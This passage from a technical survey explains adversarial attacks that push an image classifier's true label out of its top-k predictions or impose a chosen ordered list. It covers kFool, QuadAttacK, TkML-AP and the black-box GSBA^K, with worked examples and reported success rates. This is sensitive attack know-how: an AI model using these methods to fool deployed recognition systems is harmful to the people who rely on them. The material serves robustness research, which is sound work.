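and stops when this is negative. Suppose the true label's logit is 5.0 and the three leading wrong labels have 4.5, 3.0 and 2.0. A swap changes the true label's logit to 4.8 and the others to 6.0, 2.5 and 1.5. At k = 1 the attack has succeeded. At k = 3 the margin has risen from 3.0 to 3.3, so the attacker undoes the swap. The number of queries per step stays the same, but each query must return the scores of at least k + 1 labels.

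The margin misses some progress, such as a swap that only raises the second wrong label from 3.0 to 4.0. One way to reward it is to add up the gaps that remain:

max(s(true) − s[1], 0) + … + max(s(true) − s[k], 0).

In the example, this sum falls from 5.5 to 4.5, so the attacker would keep the swap.

The other attacks need similar replacements:

- **CornerSearch** would rank single changes by s[k] − s(true). Its rankings for individual labels are less useful when k > 1, because raising one label is not enough. Dropping them would cut the CIFAR-10 cost from 10,000 to 1,000 queries for each value of b.
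- **σ-zero** uses the positive part of the margin, plus 1 while the true label is still first. The new loss would use s[k] in the margin and add 1 while the true label is still in the top k.
- **PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD** would follow the gradient of s[k] − s(true) instead of the usual loss, as in the extension of FGSM.
- **GRS** would use the new margin both to propose swaps and to accept them. The gradient changes abruptly when a different label moves into k-th place, but the acceptance test would still reject any swap that made the margin worse.

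Because success at one k implies success at every smaller k, the minimum number of pixels an attack must change can only stay the same or rise with k. This does not determine how fast it rises. For LocSearchAdv on CIFAR-10, the average number of pixels changed more than doubled between k = 1 and k = 4, but the attack used a loss that ignored k.

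## kFool: a dense attack aimed at k boundaries at once

FGSM moves every pixel by an amount the attacker fixes in advance, while other dense attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) described a fast way to find such a change for k = 1, and Tursynbek and colleagues extended the method to any k with an attack called kFool. Both are white-box attacks that treat the network as linear near the current image, which turns the search into a geometry problem.

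### DeepFool's step to the nearest boundary

DeepFool starts from the label the network ranks first, which is the true label if the network classifies the image correctly. For each wrong label j, let hⱼ be the gap between the two logits, s(true) − s(j), and let wⱼ be the gradient of that gap with respect to the pixel values. The boundary between the two labels consists of the images for which hⱼ = 0. If the logits are linear in the pixels, this boundary is flat and wⱼ is perpendicular to it. Its distance from the image in L2 is

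dⱼ = hⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖₂,

and the shortest change that reaches it is

r = −(hⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖₂²) wⱼ.

The attack repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gap and its gradient for every wrong label.
2. Find the label whose boundary is nearest.
3. Move straight to that boundary.
4. Stop if the network's first label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new image, because the gradients there are different.

The steps often end exactly on a boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total change by 2% to cross it. For L-infinity, they instead divide the gap by the L1 norm of the gradient and move every pixel by the result, in whichever direction closes the gap. FGSM makes the same kind of change, but this attack calculates the step size separately for each image.

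The nearest boundary doesn't always belong to the second-ranked label. If that label is behind by 1 and its gradient has length 1, its boundary is at distance 1. If another label is behind by 2 but its gradient has length 4, its boundary is at distance 0.5.

This method gives the smallest possible change for a linear network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't guarantee this for real networks, but their changes were much smaller than those of FGSM. The table gives the average L2 norm of the change as a percentage of the image's L2 norm, with the time per image in brackets. The last column shows results for an older, slower optimisation method.

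| Dataset and network | DeepFool | FGSM | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 20% (0.11 s) | 100% (0.02 s) | 25% (over 4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 2.3% (1.1 s) | 12% (0.18 s) | 2.4% (over 50 s) |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 0.19% (0.8 s) | 4.7% (0.08 s) | none |

The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one step size per network, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images, so the easy images were changed far more than necessary. The older method adapts to each image, as DeepFool does, and its changes were only slightly larger than DeepFool's.

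### Why the true label ends up second

On a linear network, where the boundaries are flat, DeepFool's total change is 1.02 times the distance to the nearest boundary, so it can cross a second boundary only if that one is at most 2% further away. In almost every case, exactly one wrong label overtakes the true label, which drops to second. If that wrong label was originally the runner-up, the attack has only swapped the top two labels.

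DeepFool works well at k = 1 because it looks for the smallest perturbation that moves the true label out of first place. This makes it a poor attack for k > 1, since the label usually lands in second place. Real networks have curved decision boundaries, so the label can occasionally fall further, but the method doesn't aim for that.

The same geometry gives a minimum size of change for longer lists. To push the true label out of a linear network's top k, a change must move the image across at least k boundaries. The farthest of these is at least as far away as the k-th nearest boundary, so the change must be at least that long. The smallest successful change can be longer, because moving toward one boundary may move the image away from another.

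Finding the exact minimum change is harder than at k = 1 because the attacker can succeed with any k wrong labels, and each set has its own smallest change. With k = 5 and the 999 wrong labels of ImageNet, there are about 8 trillion sets. kFool avoids this search by taking the k leading wrong labels and moving the input toward all their boundaries at once.

### The direction and length of kFool's step

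Let nⱼ = wⱼ/‖wⱼ‖₂ be the unit normal to boundary j, which has length 1 and points away from the boundary, towards the side where the true label is ahead. kFool's direction comes from the sum of the k unit normals:

u = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ.

Dividing each gradient by its length stops a label with a steep gradient from dominating the sum. It also requires the attacker to compute each label's gradient separately, which takes k + 1 gradients per step, compared with one for FGSM.

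The length follows from the distances. A change r alters the distance to boundary j by nⱼ · r, so it alters the sum of the distances, D = d₁ + … + dₖ, by u · r. The smallest change that brings this sum to zero is

r = −(D / ‖u‖₂²) u in L2, and

r = −(D / ‖u‖₁) sign(u) in L-infinity.

At k = 1, u has length 1 and the L2 formula is DeepFool's step to that label's boundary.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels and a linear network has three labels, the true one and two wrong ones, A and B. The true label leads A by 1 and B by 2, and the normals are (1, 0) and (0, 1). For k = 2, both wrong labels must overtake the true one. Then u = (1, 1) and D = 3, so both formulas give the step (−1.5, −1.5).

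| Change | Lead over A | Lead over B | Place of the true label | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | first | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0), DeepFool without the extra 2% | 0 | 2 | tied for first with A | 1 | 1 |
| (−1.5, −1.5), kFool's first step | −0.5 | 0.5 | second | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| (−1, −2), smallest sufficient change | 0 | 0 | tied with both | 2.24 | 2 |
| (−2, −2), further in kFool's direction | −1 | 0 | tied for second with B | 2.83 | 2 |

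The last two changes end in ties, so moving very slightly further would complete the attack. kFool's first step overshoots A's boundary and stops short of B's. The formula makes the leads sum to zero, but the attacker needs each lead to be negative.

Continuing in the same direction to (−2, −2) does work, but the change is 1.26 times the smallest L2 size. Its L-infinity size is the smallest possible, because the second pixel has to drop by 2 anyway and lowering the first by 2 doesn't increase the largest change. If k normals are all at right angles to each other, the change in kFool's direction can be up to √k times the smallest L2 size, or about 2.2 times at k = 5. The ratio is largest when one boundary is distant and the other k − 1 are very close.

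kFool's direction would have helped in the earlier three-pixel example, where following the gradient of the label in k-th place raised B but not A. The gradients there were (−4, 2, 2) for A and (1, 3, 3) for B. After scaling to length 1, their sum is about (−0.59, 1.10, 1.10), so the L-infinity step lowers the first pixel and raises the other two, which is the change that succeeded. The first step again falls short, at 0.048 per pixel when a little over 0.08 is necessary.

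### After the first step

The next step depends on how a program treats a boundary that the image has already crossed. If it uses signed distances, which are −0.5 and 0.5 in the two-pixel example, D is zero and so is the next step. On a linear network, the attack would stall. A nonlinear network would have different gradients at the new image, which usually makes D nonzero again.

DeepFool's 2% extension would not make the attack succeed, because it gives (−1.53, −1.53), which still leaves B behind by 0.47. The extension would have to exceed 33% to work in this example.

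DeepFool's formula uses the absolute value of each gap. This makes no difference at k = 1, because the attack ends as soon as one gap changes sign, but it greatly changes kFool's sum. The absolute distances add up to 1, so the second step is (−0.5, −0.5). This step leads to (−2, −2), and a 2% extension then finishes the attack.

An attacker could also leave out every boundary the image has already crossed. The second step would then be (0, −0.5), bringing the total to (−1.5, −2), with an L2 size of 2.5 instead of 2.83. But if the network's boundaries are curved, the move towards B could put the true label back ahead of A.

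### Against FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Tursynbek and colleagues describe kFool as fast and accurate. In their tests, FGSM's fooling rate fell steeply as k rose. But FGSM is a weak baseline here, because it took only one step, of a size that suited k = 1, whereas kFool can continue until the true label has left the top k.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, which *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* adapted to longer lists, is harder to beat. It weighs the size of the change against the attack's success and has to search for the right balance. The longer of the paper's two settings tries nine balances, with 1,000 gradient steps for each.

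kFool has no balance to search for, so it should need far less computation. But it stops at the first success, without going back to remove parts of the change that turned out to be unnecessary, and it gives near and distant boundaries equal weight. Its changes are therefore likely to be larger.

The Carlini–Wagner attack is probably better for measuring how small a change can defeat a network, since an attack that makes needlessly large changes makes the network look more robust than it is. kFool is probably more practical for processing many thousands of images, or as one component of a larger attack.

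*TkML-AP* (2021), a paper on images with several correct labels, reports weaker results for kFool. In its experiments, which used a modified kFool, an attack succeeded only if it pushed every correct label out of the top k. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 labels, kFool succeeded on 93.7% of images at k = 3 and 88.7% at k = 10, with a limit of 1,000 iterations. The paper's own attack reached 99.6% and 98.3%, and kFool's changes to the images were three to eight times as large.

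On MS COCO, which has 80 labels, kFool's success rate fell from 68.1% at k = 10 to 51.2% at k = 40. The task is harder than the one kFool was built for, so these figures are weak evidence of its success rate on images with a single label. But an attack that fails after 1,000 iterations has probably stopped making progress, and *TkML-AP* points out that the modified kFool is not guaranteed to find an optimal solution.

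### PGD and longer lists

PGD becomes a top-k attack if the attacker gives it the same rank-margin loss as the extended FGSM. Unlike kFool, PGD requires the attacker to limit the size of the change in advance, so finding the smallest limit that works means running it several times.

If the limit is generous, the new loss adds little to PGD. *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* reports where the true label ranked after attacks designed for k = 1 on ResNet-50. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly. The top-k fooling rates below are 100% minus the published shares, assuming those shares cover all the images. MI-FGSM is iterative FGSM with momentum, so each step also carries over part of the earlier gradients.

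| Attack | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Average rank of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 80.7% | 74.5% | 62.2% | 47.2% | 10.8% | 44 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 88.0% | 56.1% | 307 |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.1% | 94.0% | 67.7% | 404 |

Both iterative attacks removed the true label from the top five on more than 93% of images, although neither used k. They keep lowering the label's probability after it has lost first place, whereas DeepFool stops there. They also change the image more. The reason to use kFool is therefore the small size of its changes, since an attacker who can make large changes has simpler options.

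An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice of competing labels matters in these attacks. They divided the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. When T is small, nearly all of the upward push goes to the leading wrong label, much as in DeepFool. When T is large, every wrong label gets a similar push. With 20 steps on ResNet-50, the true label's average rank out of 1,000 was 77 for T = 1/100, 753 for the usual T = 1 and 999.6 for T = 8. kFool falls between these extremes, since it gives equal weight to k labels and none to the others. That suits an attacker who only wants to push the true label below place k, but there is no reason to expect the label to fall much further.

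A label just outside the list can easily return to it. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to images they had attacked with the usual loss, the true label's average rank rose from 753 to 71, still far outside the top five. After a minimal attack such as kFool, the true label may be in place k + 1 with almost the same score as the label above it, so weak noise, or rounding the pixels to save the image as a file, could put it back. An attacker who needs the attack to survive such processing has to push the image further past the boundaries than kFool does.

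### One change for every image

Tursynbek and colleagues also used kFool to build universal perturbations, each a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Computing the pattern requires white-box access to the network and a collection of images, but applying it to a new image takes one addition and no further access.

The procedure builds the pattern v gradually:

1. Start with v = 0.
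2. Add v to the next image in the collection. If the original label has already left the top k, go on to another image.
3. Otherwise run kFool from this altered image to find the extra change that removes the label.
4. Add the extra change to v. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit.
5. Keep going through the collection until v fools a large enough share of the images.

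The ordinary universal attack runs the same loop with DeepFool and k = 1. Step 4 can undo earlier progress, since a change that helps with one image may restore the label of another, and enforcing the size limit reverses some of the gains. The loop is therefore not guaranteed to reach its target.

Tursynbek and colleagues report that their patterns, which do not depend on the image being altered, removed the true label from the top k for most natural images. They also report that the method outperformed existing universal attacks.

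Aiming at k boundaries probably matters less for a universal pattern than for a change made for one image. DeepFool moves the true label just behind one wrong label on the current image, but the universal pattern v also contains the changes found for all the other images, and these can push the label well below second place.

*TkML-AP* tested the universal version of kFool, again modified, on images with several correct labels. On PASCAL VOC, with the pattern's L2 norm limited to 100, the modified kFool failed to reach a 70% success rate within 20 passes through the images for any k from 1 to 3. The paper's own universal attack reached that target for all three values of k.

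A reusable pattern would be most valuable against a system whose parameters the attacker does not know. But changes made for a single image lose much of their success on longer lists when used against another network. Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with the usual loss, then tried the images on DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network. There, 75.4% of the attacks still succeeded at k = 1, but the true label's average rank was 34, compared with 753 on ResNet-50. On Inception-v3, a less similar network, the success rate was 34.8% and the average rank was 7.5.

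## Attacks that dictate the list or face several true labels

To succeed at k > 1, kFool and the other attacks described so far only have to push the true label out of the list, whichever labels replace it. Papers also use "top-k attack" for three other goals, and success rates cannot be compared across goals.

### Four goals on one example

Suppose a network with five labels returns the top two, and it ranks a picture of a cat as cat, dog, fox, car, ship. An attacker might want to:

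1. expel the true label, so that "cat" is not in the list
2. get one target, such as "ship", into the list
3. make the list equal a chosen set, such as "ship" and "car" in either order
4. make the list equal a chosen order, such as "ship" first and "car" second.

| Ranking after the attack | "Cat" expelled | "Ship" in the list | List is the chosen set | List is in the chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
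| dog, fox, cat, ship, car | yes | no | no | no |
| cat, ship, dog, fox, car | no | yes | no | no |
| dog, ship, cat, fox, car | yes | yes | no | no |
| car, ship, cat, dog, fox | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ship, car, cat, dog, fox | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An attack that produces the chosen order achieves all four goals, as long as the true label is not one of the chosen labels. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a longer list makes the first goal (pushing the true label out) harder and the second (getting a target label in) easier.

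The term "targeted" is ambiguous. Reza and colleagues use it for attacks that aim at a chosen set of labels, as does *TkML-AP*, while other papers use it for a chosen order or a single label. Aiming for a chosen order is much stricter than aiming for a chosen set, because five labels can appear in 120 different orders.

### Getting one target into the list

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, measured how often a chosen target class entered the top five. They put a second object, the carrier, in the background of a picture, then used gradients from ResNet-50 to steer an image generator towards a picture that ResNet-50 would assign to the target class. They did not limit the change by any norm, but checked that people still recognised the main subject. They tested 600 pairs, made from 20 subjects and 30 ImageNet target classes.

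The table shows two of their three methods. One repaints the background and then attacks the finished picture, while the other attacks during the repainting. The carrier is either an object from another class or an example of the target class.

| Method and carrier | Target ranked first | Target in top five | Target in top five, if absent before the attack | Target in top five on other networks |
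|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carrier | 93.3% | 98.0% | not given | 2.2% |
| Attack after repainting, other object | 95.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 3.0% |
| Attack after repainting, target object | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 52.1% |
| Attack during repainting, other object | 29.7% | 55.8% | 55.4% | 5.1% |
| Attack during repainting, target object | 74.2% | 90.7% | 82.5% | 55.1% |

The fourth row shows that entering the list can be much easier than leading it. In the last row, the picture actually contains the target object. If a share q of the pictures already had the target in the top five and all of them kept it, then q + (1 − q) × 0.825 = 0.907, so q is about 47%. If some of them lost it, q must be higher. The visible object therefore probably explains much of the high success rates on other networks, so those rates are weak evidence that the adversarial changes themselves transfer. All of these attacks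 can succeed even if the subject's own label stays in the top five.

### A loss for a chosen order

An attacker may want a particular order so that the list looks plausible. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, imagine a tool that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. If an attacker makes the tool rank a "very high" case as "moderate, low, minimal", the result looks like an ordinary low-risk case, whereas "low, very high, minimal" might make a doctor check. But their experiments used random lists. For a picture of an agama lizard, one list began with "sea cucumber", "barrow" and "odometer". The experiments therefore tested whether an attacker can produce a given order, but not whether anyone would overlook it.

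Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, introduced the ordered goal and adapted Carlini and Wagner's loss to it. Let t₁, …, tₖ be the targets in the required order and s(j) the logit of label j. The extended loss is the sum of k terms, and term i is

max(0, highest logit outside {t₁, …, tᵢ} − s(tᵢ)).

This is called a hinge loss because each term is zero once its condition holds. The first term is zero when t₁ leads every other label, the second when t₂ leads every label except t₁, and so on. The whole loss is zero only when the order is right. QuadAttacK's version of the formula differs slightly but is zero in the same cases. The attack minimises the size of the change plus λ times this loss.

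The loss ignores some mistakes until late in the attack. Suppose the attacker wants "ship" first and "car" second, and the logits are 5 for "cat", 4 for "ship" and 3.5 for "car", with the other two labels far behind. The loss is (5 − 4) + (5 − 3.5) = 2.5. Swapping the logits of "ship" and "car" puts them in the wrong order, but the loss stays at 2.5 because it compares both with "cat".

### Adversarial distillation

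Distillation normally means training one network to reproduce another's output probabilities. In Zhang and Wu's version, the attacker chooses a set of output probabilities with the required order and changes the image until the network's output approximates them.

They give the first target a logit of 10 and each later target 0.3 less than the one before. The remaining labels get logits near zero, adjusted by how similar their names are to the targets' names according to a model of word meanings. Without that adjustment, softmax gives "ship" 57.4%, "car" 42.6% and each other label about 0.003% in the five-label example.

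The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities p and the desired probabilities q:

Σ p(j) log(p(j)/q(j)).

It is zero when the two match exactly, and it heavily penalises probability left on a label that should have almost none. If "cat" still has a probability of 0.3, its term alone is about 2.8. But the order can be right long before the probabilities match, so the attack may keep pursuing a match that its goal doesn't require.

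Zhang and Wu tested both losses with five random targets per image. They tried nine values of λ, with either 30 or 1,000 steps for each. With 30 steps, the hinge loss succeeded on 29.3% of images on ResNet-50 and 73.7% on DenseNet-121, compared with 80.7% and 92.7% for the distillation loss. With 1,000 steps, both losses succeeded on every image, so the failures at 30 steps came from stopping too early. The distillation loss needed smaller changes at 1,000 steps, with an average L2 size of 1.35 on ResNet-50 and 1.29 on DenseNet-121, compared with 2.16 and 1.89 for the hinge loss.

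### QuadAttacK

Paniagua and colleagues replace both losses with an exact calculation in the last layer of the network. That layer computes the logits from a list of numbers called the feature vector, and it is linear:

logits = Az + B,

where z is the feature vector and A and B are fixed. Any required order is then a set of linear inequalities in z. For "ship" then "car" with five labels, "ship" must beat "car", and "car" must beat "cat", "dog" and "fox".

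Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Run the current image through the network to get its feature vector z.
2. Find the nearest feature vector ẑ that satisfies every inequality by a margin of 0.2.
3. Use the gradient to change the image so that its feature vector moves towards ẑ, while keeping the change to the image small.
4. Cut pixel values off at the valid range and start again.

Step 2 is a quadratic program: it minimises a quadratic function (here a squared distance) under linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems reliably. The rest of the network is not linear, so an image with exactly the features ẑ may not exist, and one step rarely finishes the attack.

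The earlier example shows the difference from the hinge loss. For simplicity, suppose the features are the logits themselves.

| Logits of ship, car and cat | Hinge loss | Nearest logits in the required order | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 3.5, 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.37, 4.17, 3.97 | 1.28 |
| 3.5, 4.0, 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.37, 4.17, 3.97 | 1.36 |

In the first case, QuadAttacK raises "car" more than "ship" because "car" is further behind, but leaves "ship" ahead. In the second, it raises "ship" by 0.87 and "car" by only 0.17, which corrects the order.

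Paniagua and colleagues compared the three methods on 1,000 ImageNet images that every network had classified correctly. They ran each attack with nine values of λ, using 30 steps per value. The table gives success rates for five random targets in a required order, with the average L2 size of the successful changes in brackets. ViT-B and DeiT-S are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

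| Network | Hinge loss | Distillation | QuadAttacK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.2% (3.35) | 95.0% (1.93) | 99.5% (1.61) |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.7% (2.99) | 96.9% (1.56) | 99.3% (1.49) |
| ViT-B | 10.7% (3.14) | 45.8% (3.07) | 75.3% (2.98) |
| DeiT-S | 22.0% (2.88) | 72.7% (2.71) | 95.3% (1.96) |

The two older methods did better here than in Zhang and Wu's tests with the same number of steps. One likely reason is that Paniagua and colleagues reset the optimiser after a few warm-up steps, which they found improved every method.

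For longer lists, they used a single value of λ and 60 steps. These are QuadAttacK's results:

| Network | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.8% (5.06) | 94.0% (6.44) | 25.5% (7.74) |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.6% (4.63) | 98.5% (6.18) | 91.8% (7.80) |
| ViT-B | 84.8% (5.08) | 70.6% (6.28) | 59.6% (8.65) |
| DeiT-S | 97.8% (3.76) | 93.1% (5.55) | 75.0% (7.04) |

On every network, the success rate falls and the change to the image grows as k increases. With the same 60 steps, distillation succeeded on 10.0% of images on ResNet-50 and 51.1% on DenseNet-121 at k = 10, and both older methods failed completely at k = 15 and k = 20. The size of the change depends heavily on the number of steps. Trying nine values of λ in QuadAttacK at k = 10 reduced the average change on ResNet-50 from 5.06 to 1.94, with almost the same success rate.

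Comparing the attacks at equal step counts also favours QuadAttacK, whose steps are slower because each one requires solving a quadratic program. On ResNet-50 it completed 2.47 steps per second, while distillation completed 32.02. Distillation could therefore take about 780 steps in the time QuadAttacK needs for 60. Distillation reached 100% at k = 5 when Zhang and Wu gave it enough steps, so it might also do much better on longer lists if given equal time. On ViT-B, QuadAttacK was only four times slower.

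### What a chosen order implies for the true label

The target lists in these experiments never include the true label, so every successful ordered attack also pushes that label out of the top k. The size of a successful ordered attack is therefore an upper limit on the change needed to push the label out.

The most useful limit comes from Zhang and Wu's test with easy targets, the five wrong labels that scored highest on the original image. With 1,000 steps per value of λ, distillation put these labels in the required order for every image on ResNet-50, using changes with an average L2 size of 0.65. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255, the smallest recordable step, has an L2 size of about 1.52. On average, an attacker with white-box access can therefore push the true label out of the top five with a change less than half that size. When the targets were the five lowest-scoring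 labels, the average size was 1.47.

The true minimum is probably smaller than 0.65, because an attacker who only wants to remove the true label from the list can use any five wrong labels in any order. A failed ordered attack is also weak evidence that the true label stayed in the list. QuadAttacK succeeded on 25.5% of images against ResNet-50 at k = 20, but the true label may have left the list on some of the other 74.5% too, because an attack counts as a failure if just two targets are in the wrong order.

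These limits apply only to an attacker who has the network's parameters. Paniagua and colleagues note that QuadAttacK's images do not transfer easily to other networks, because the attack is fitted to one network's features.

### Pictures with several true labels

A picture of a street may correctly have the labels "person", "car" and "dog". *TkML-AP* describes a white-box attack on networks that give each label its own score between 0 and 1 and return the k highest. Its loss is

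max(0, highest score of any true label − (k + 1)-th highest score of all labels).

If the highest-scoring true label is below the list, so are all the other true labels. With a single true label, this is the rank margin with negative values replaced by zero.

Suppose a picture shows a cat and a dog, and k = 2. The scores are 0.9 for "cat", 0.7 for "dog", 0.4 for "fox", 0.2 for "car" and 0.1 for "ship". The loss is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Its gradient depends only on "cat" and "fox", so the attack instead uses the average gap between "cat" and every label outside the list, which is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.67. This average is never smaller than the original loss, and reducing it raises the scores of all labels outside the list.

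On MS COCO, where images have 3.67 true labels on average, the attack succeeded on all 1,000 test images at k = 3, 5 and 10, a slightly higher success rate than on PASCAL VOC.

The same paper also tests a targeted version, meant to fill the list with a chosen set of labels. Its loss is the sum of the k highest scores minus the sum of the targets' scores, which is zero when the targets fill the list. With the perturbation's L2 norm limited to 2, the attack's success rate on MS COCO fell from 99.9% at k = 3 to 94.5% at k = 10 for random targets, and from 91.4% to 73.1% when the targets were the lowest-scoring labels.

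The experimenters also tested an attack aimed at k = 3 on longer lists, to see what happens when the attacker gets the list length wrong.

| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 99.6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| MS COCO | 100% | 26.5% | 3.9% |

PASCAL VOC has 1.43 true labels per image on average. Most of its images have only one, so the result is good evidence about pushing a single true label out of the list. As with other minimal attacks, the label usually ends up just below the list, so an attacker who doesn't know k has to push it below the longest list the system might return.

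### One label leaves or all of them leave

When an image has several true labels, pushing "the true label" out of the list can mean removing one of them or all of them. The loss in *TkML-AP* is designed to remove all of them, but the attack succeeds, and stops, under a weaker condition, as soon as the prediction is no longer correct. If the image has at most k true labels, the prediction is correct when the list contains all of them. If it has k or more, the prediction is correct when the list contains only true labels.

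Suppose the true labels are "cat" and "dog", and the ranking after the attack is cat, fox, car, dog, ship.

| k | List | Have all true labels left? | Success by the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | no | no |
| 2 | cat, fox | no | yes |
| 3 | cat, fox, car | no | yes |
| 4 | cat, fox, car, dog | no | no |

"Cat" is still first, and the attack fails at k = 1 but counts as a success at k = 2 and k = 3. Success at one k therefore no longer guarantees success at every smaller k. *TkML-AP* states that this guarantee holds for its attack, which is true if success requires all the true labels to leave the top k, but not under the paper's own formula. The success rates it reports for the modified kFool use the same formula, so they may also count images where only one of several true labels left the top k.

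Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Measures are Unreliable*, remove only some of the true labels from the list. They argue that a victim is more likely to suspect an attack if every true label disappears. Their attack pushes the chosen labels out of the list and raises other true labels to fill the gaps.

In one test on MS COCO, they removed the label "person" from the top five. They used only images with at least six true labels, so the list could still be entirely correct afterwards. They compared their attack with a version of the *TkML-AP* attack that also targeted only "person". Both attacks pushed the label out of the top five for almost every image. The share of correct labels in the list fell by 49 percentage points with *TkML-AP*, or about two and a half of the five places, but by 8 points with their own attack. Their perturbations were also smaller, with an average L2 size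 of 1.64 compared with 2.04. An attack that isn't designed to keep the other true labels will often remove several of them too.

If Sun and colleagues' attack works perfectly, it removes "person" from the list, and five other true labels fill it. Under the formula in *TkML-AP*, that result would count as a failed attack.

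## GSBA^K: a dense black-box attack on the top-K list

Most attacks that choose which labels appear on the list, or that handle inputs with several true labels, use the network's gradients, but GSBA^K, which Reza and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, needs only queries. The name stands for "geometric score-based black-box attack", and K is the length of the list, written k below. The untargeted version tries to push the true label off the list with the smallest possible L2 change to the input.

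*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes local search as a score-based attack too, but GSBA^K reads more of the scores. It uses the gap

F = s[k] − s(true),

which is the rank margin with its sign reversed, so the attack has succeeded once F is positive.

### From the original image to the boundary

The untargeted attack works as follows:

1. Submit several copies of the image, each with different low-frequency noise, and use the scores to estimate the direction in which F rises fastest.
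2. Move the image in that direction, in steps, until the true label leaves the list.
3. Search the straight line back to the original image for the boundary, where F = 0. Each query halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
4. Estimate the gradient of F again at the boundary.
5. Use it to find a boundary point closer to the original image, then return to step 4 until the queries run out.

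Here is a simple version of the gradient estimate, for an invented image with four pixels in a row. The true label is "cat", with probability 0.50, and k = 2. The second-best wrong label is "fox", with 0.15, so F = −0.35. The attacker tries three noise patterns.

| Noise | Cat | Fox | F | Change in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.46 | 0.17 | −0.29 | +0.06 |
| (+0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.51 | 0.14 | −0.37 | −0.02 |
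| (+0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | 0.50 | 0.16 | −0.34 | +0.01 |

Multiplying each pattern by its change in F and adding the results gives (0.005, 0.009, −0.003, −0.007). Scaled to length 1, this is about (0.39, 0.70, −0.23, −0.55). The attacker therefore brightens the first two pixels and darkens the other two. The first pattern contributes most because it closed the gap most, and the second has its signs flipped because it widened the gap.

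Three patterns say a lot about four pixels, but a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If F is linear and the attacker uses N random patterns in n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

√(N/(N + n)).

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. With 100 patterns and n = 150,528, the cosine is 0.026. Using low-frequency noise, which varies smoothly across the picture, reduces n. For example, keeping the lowest quarter of the horizontal and vertical frequencies leaves 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 dimensions and raises the cosine to 0.10, if the gradient lies entirely within them.

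Real gradients also contain higher frequencies, which this noise cannot detect. In the example, restricting the noise helps as long as the low frequencies hold more than a quarter of the gradient's length. They would hold a quarter if the gradient's energy were spread evenly over all frequencies.

Even with a cosine of 0.10, the attacker has to move about ten times as far as with the exact gradient to raise F by the same amount. The first boundary point is therefore usually much further from the original image than necessary, and most of the attack consists of moving it closer.

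### Along a semicircle

The method for bringing it closer comes from an earlier attack on single labels, which Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, designed for attackers who see only the top label. Let R be the distance between the original image and the current boundary point. The attacker draws a semicircle with the line between them as its diameter, bending towards the estimated gradient. A point on it, seen from the original image at an angle ψ to the diameter, lies at a distance of

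R cos ψ.

Every other point on the semicircle is therefore closer to the original image than the current one.

If the boundary is flat, the shortest route to it meets it at a right angle. Any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, so the semicircle passes through the nearest boundary point in its plane. If the diameter R is 4 and the shortest route makes an angle of 60° with the diameter, that point is 4 × cos 60° = 2 away.

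To find it, the attacker tries 45°, which still fools the network, and then 67.5°, which does not. They repeatedly halve the range between 0° and 67.5°, trying 33.75°, 50.6°, 59.1° and further angles until they are close enough to 60°.

An attacker who instead moved straight along the estimated gradient would meet the boundary farther away whenever the estimate was wrong. With an error of 20° within the plane, the distance would be 2/cos 20° ≈ 2.13, while the semicircle would still lead to a boundary point at distance 2.

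It cannot correct an error that tilts the plane itself, and in high-dimensional spaces most of the error does this. Suppose the part of the estimate perpendicular to the diameter has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient. The nearest boundary point in the plane is then 2/√(0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 3.92 away, so the round shortens the change by only 2%. This is why the attack needs many rounds and CGBA uses more noise samples in later ones.

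Longer lists cause another difficulty, because several boundaries can meet at a corner. In the two-pixel kFool example, the true label led A by 1 and B by 2, and the smallest change that let both overtake it was (−1, −2), where their boundaries cross. Suppose an attacker with exact gradients starts the semicircle search from (−2, −2).

| Boundary point | Label in second place among the wrong ones | L2 size |
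|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | B | 2.83 |
| (−1, −2.41) | A | 2.61 |
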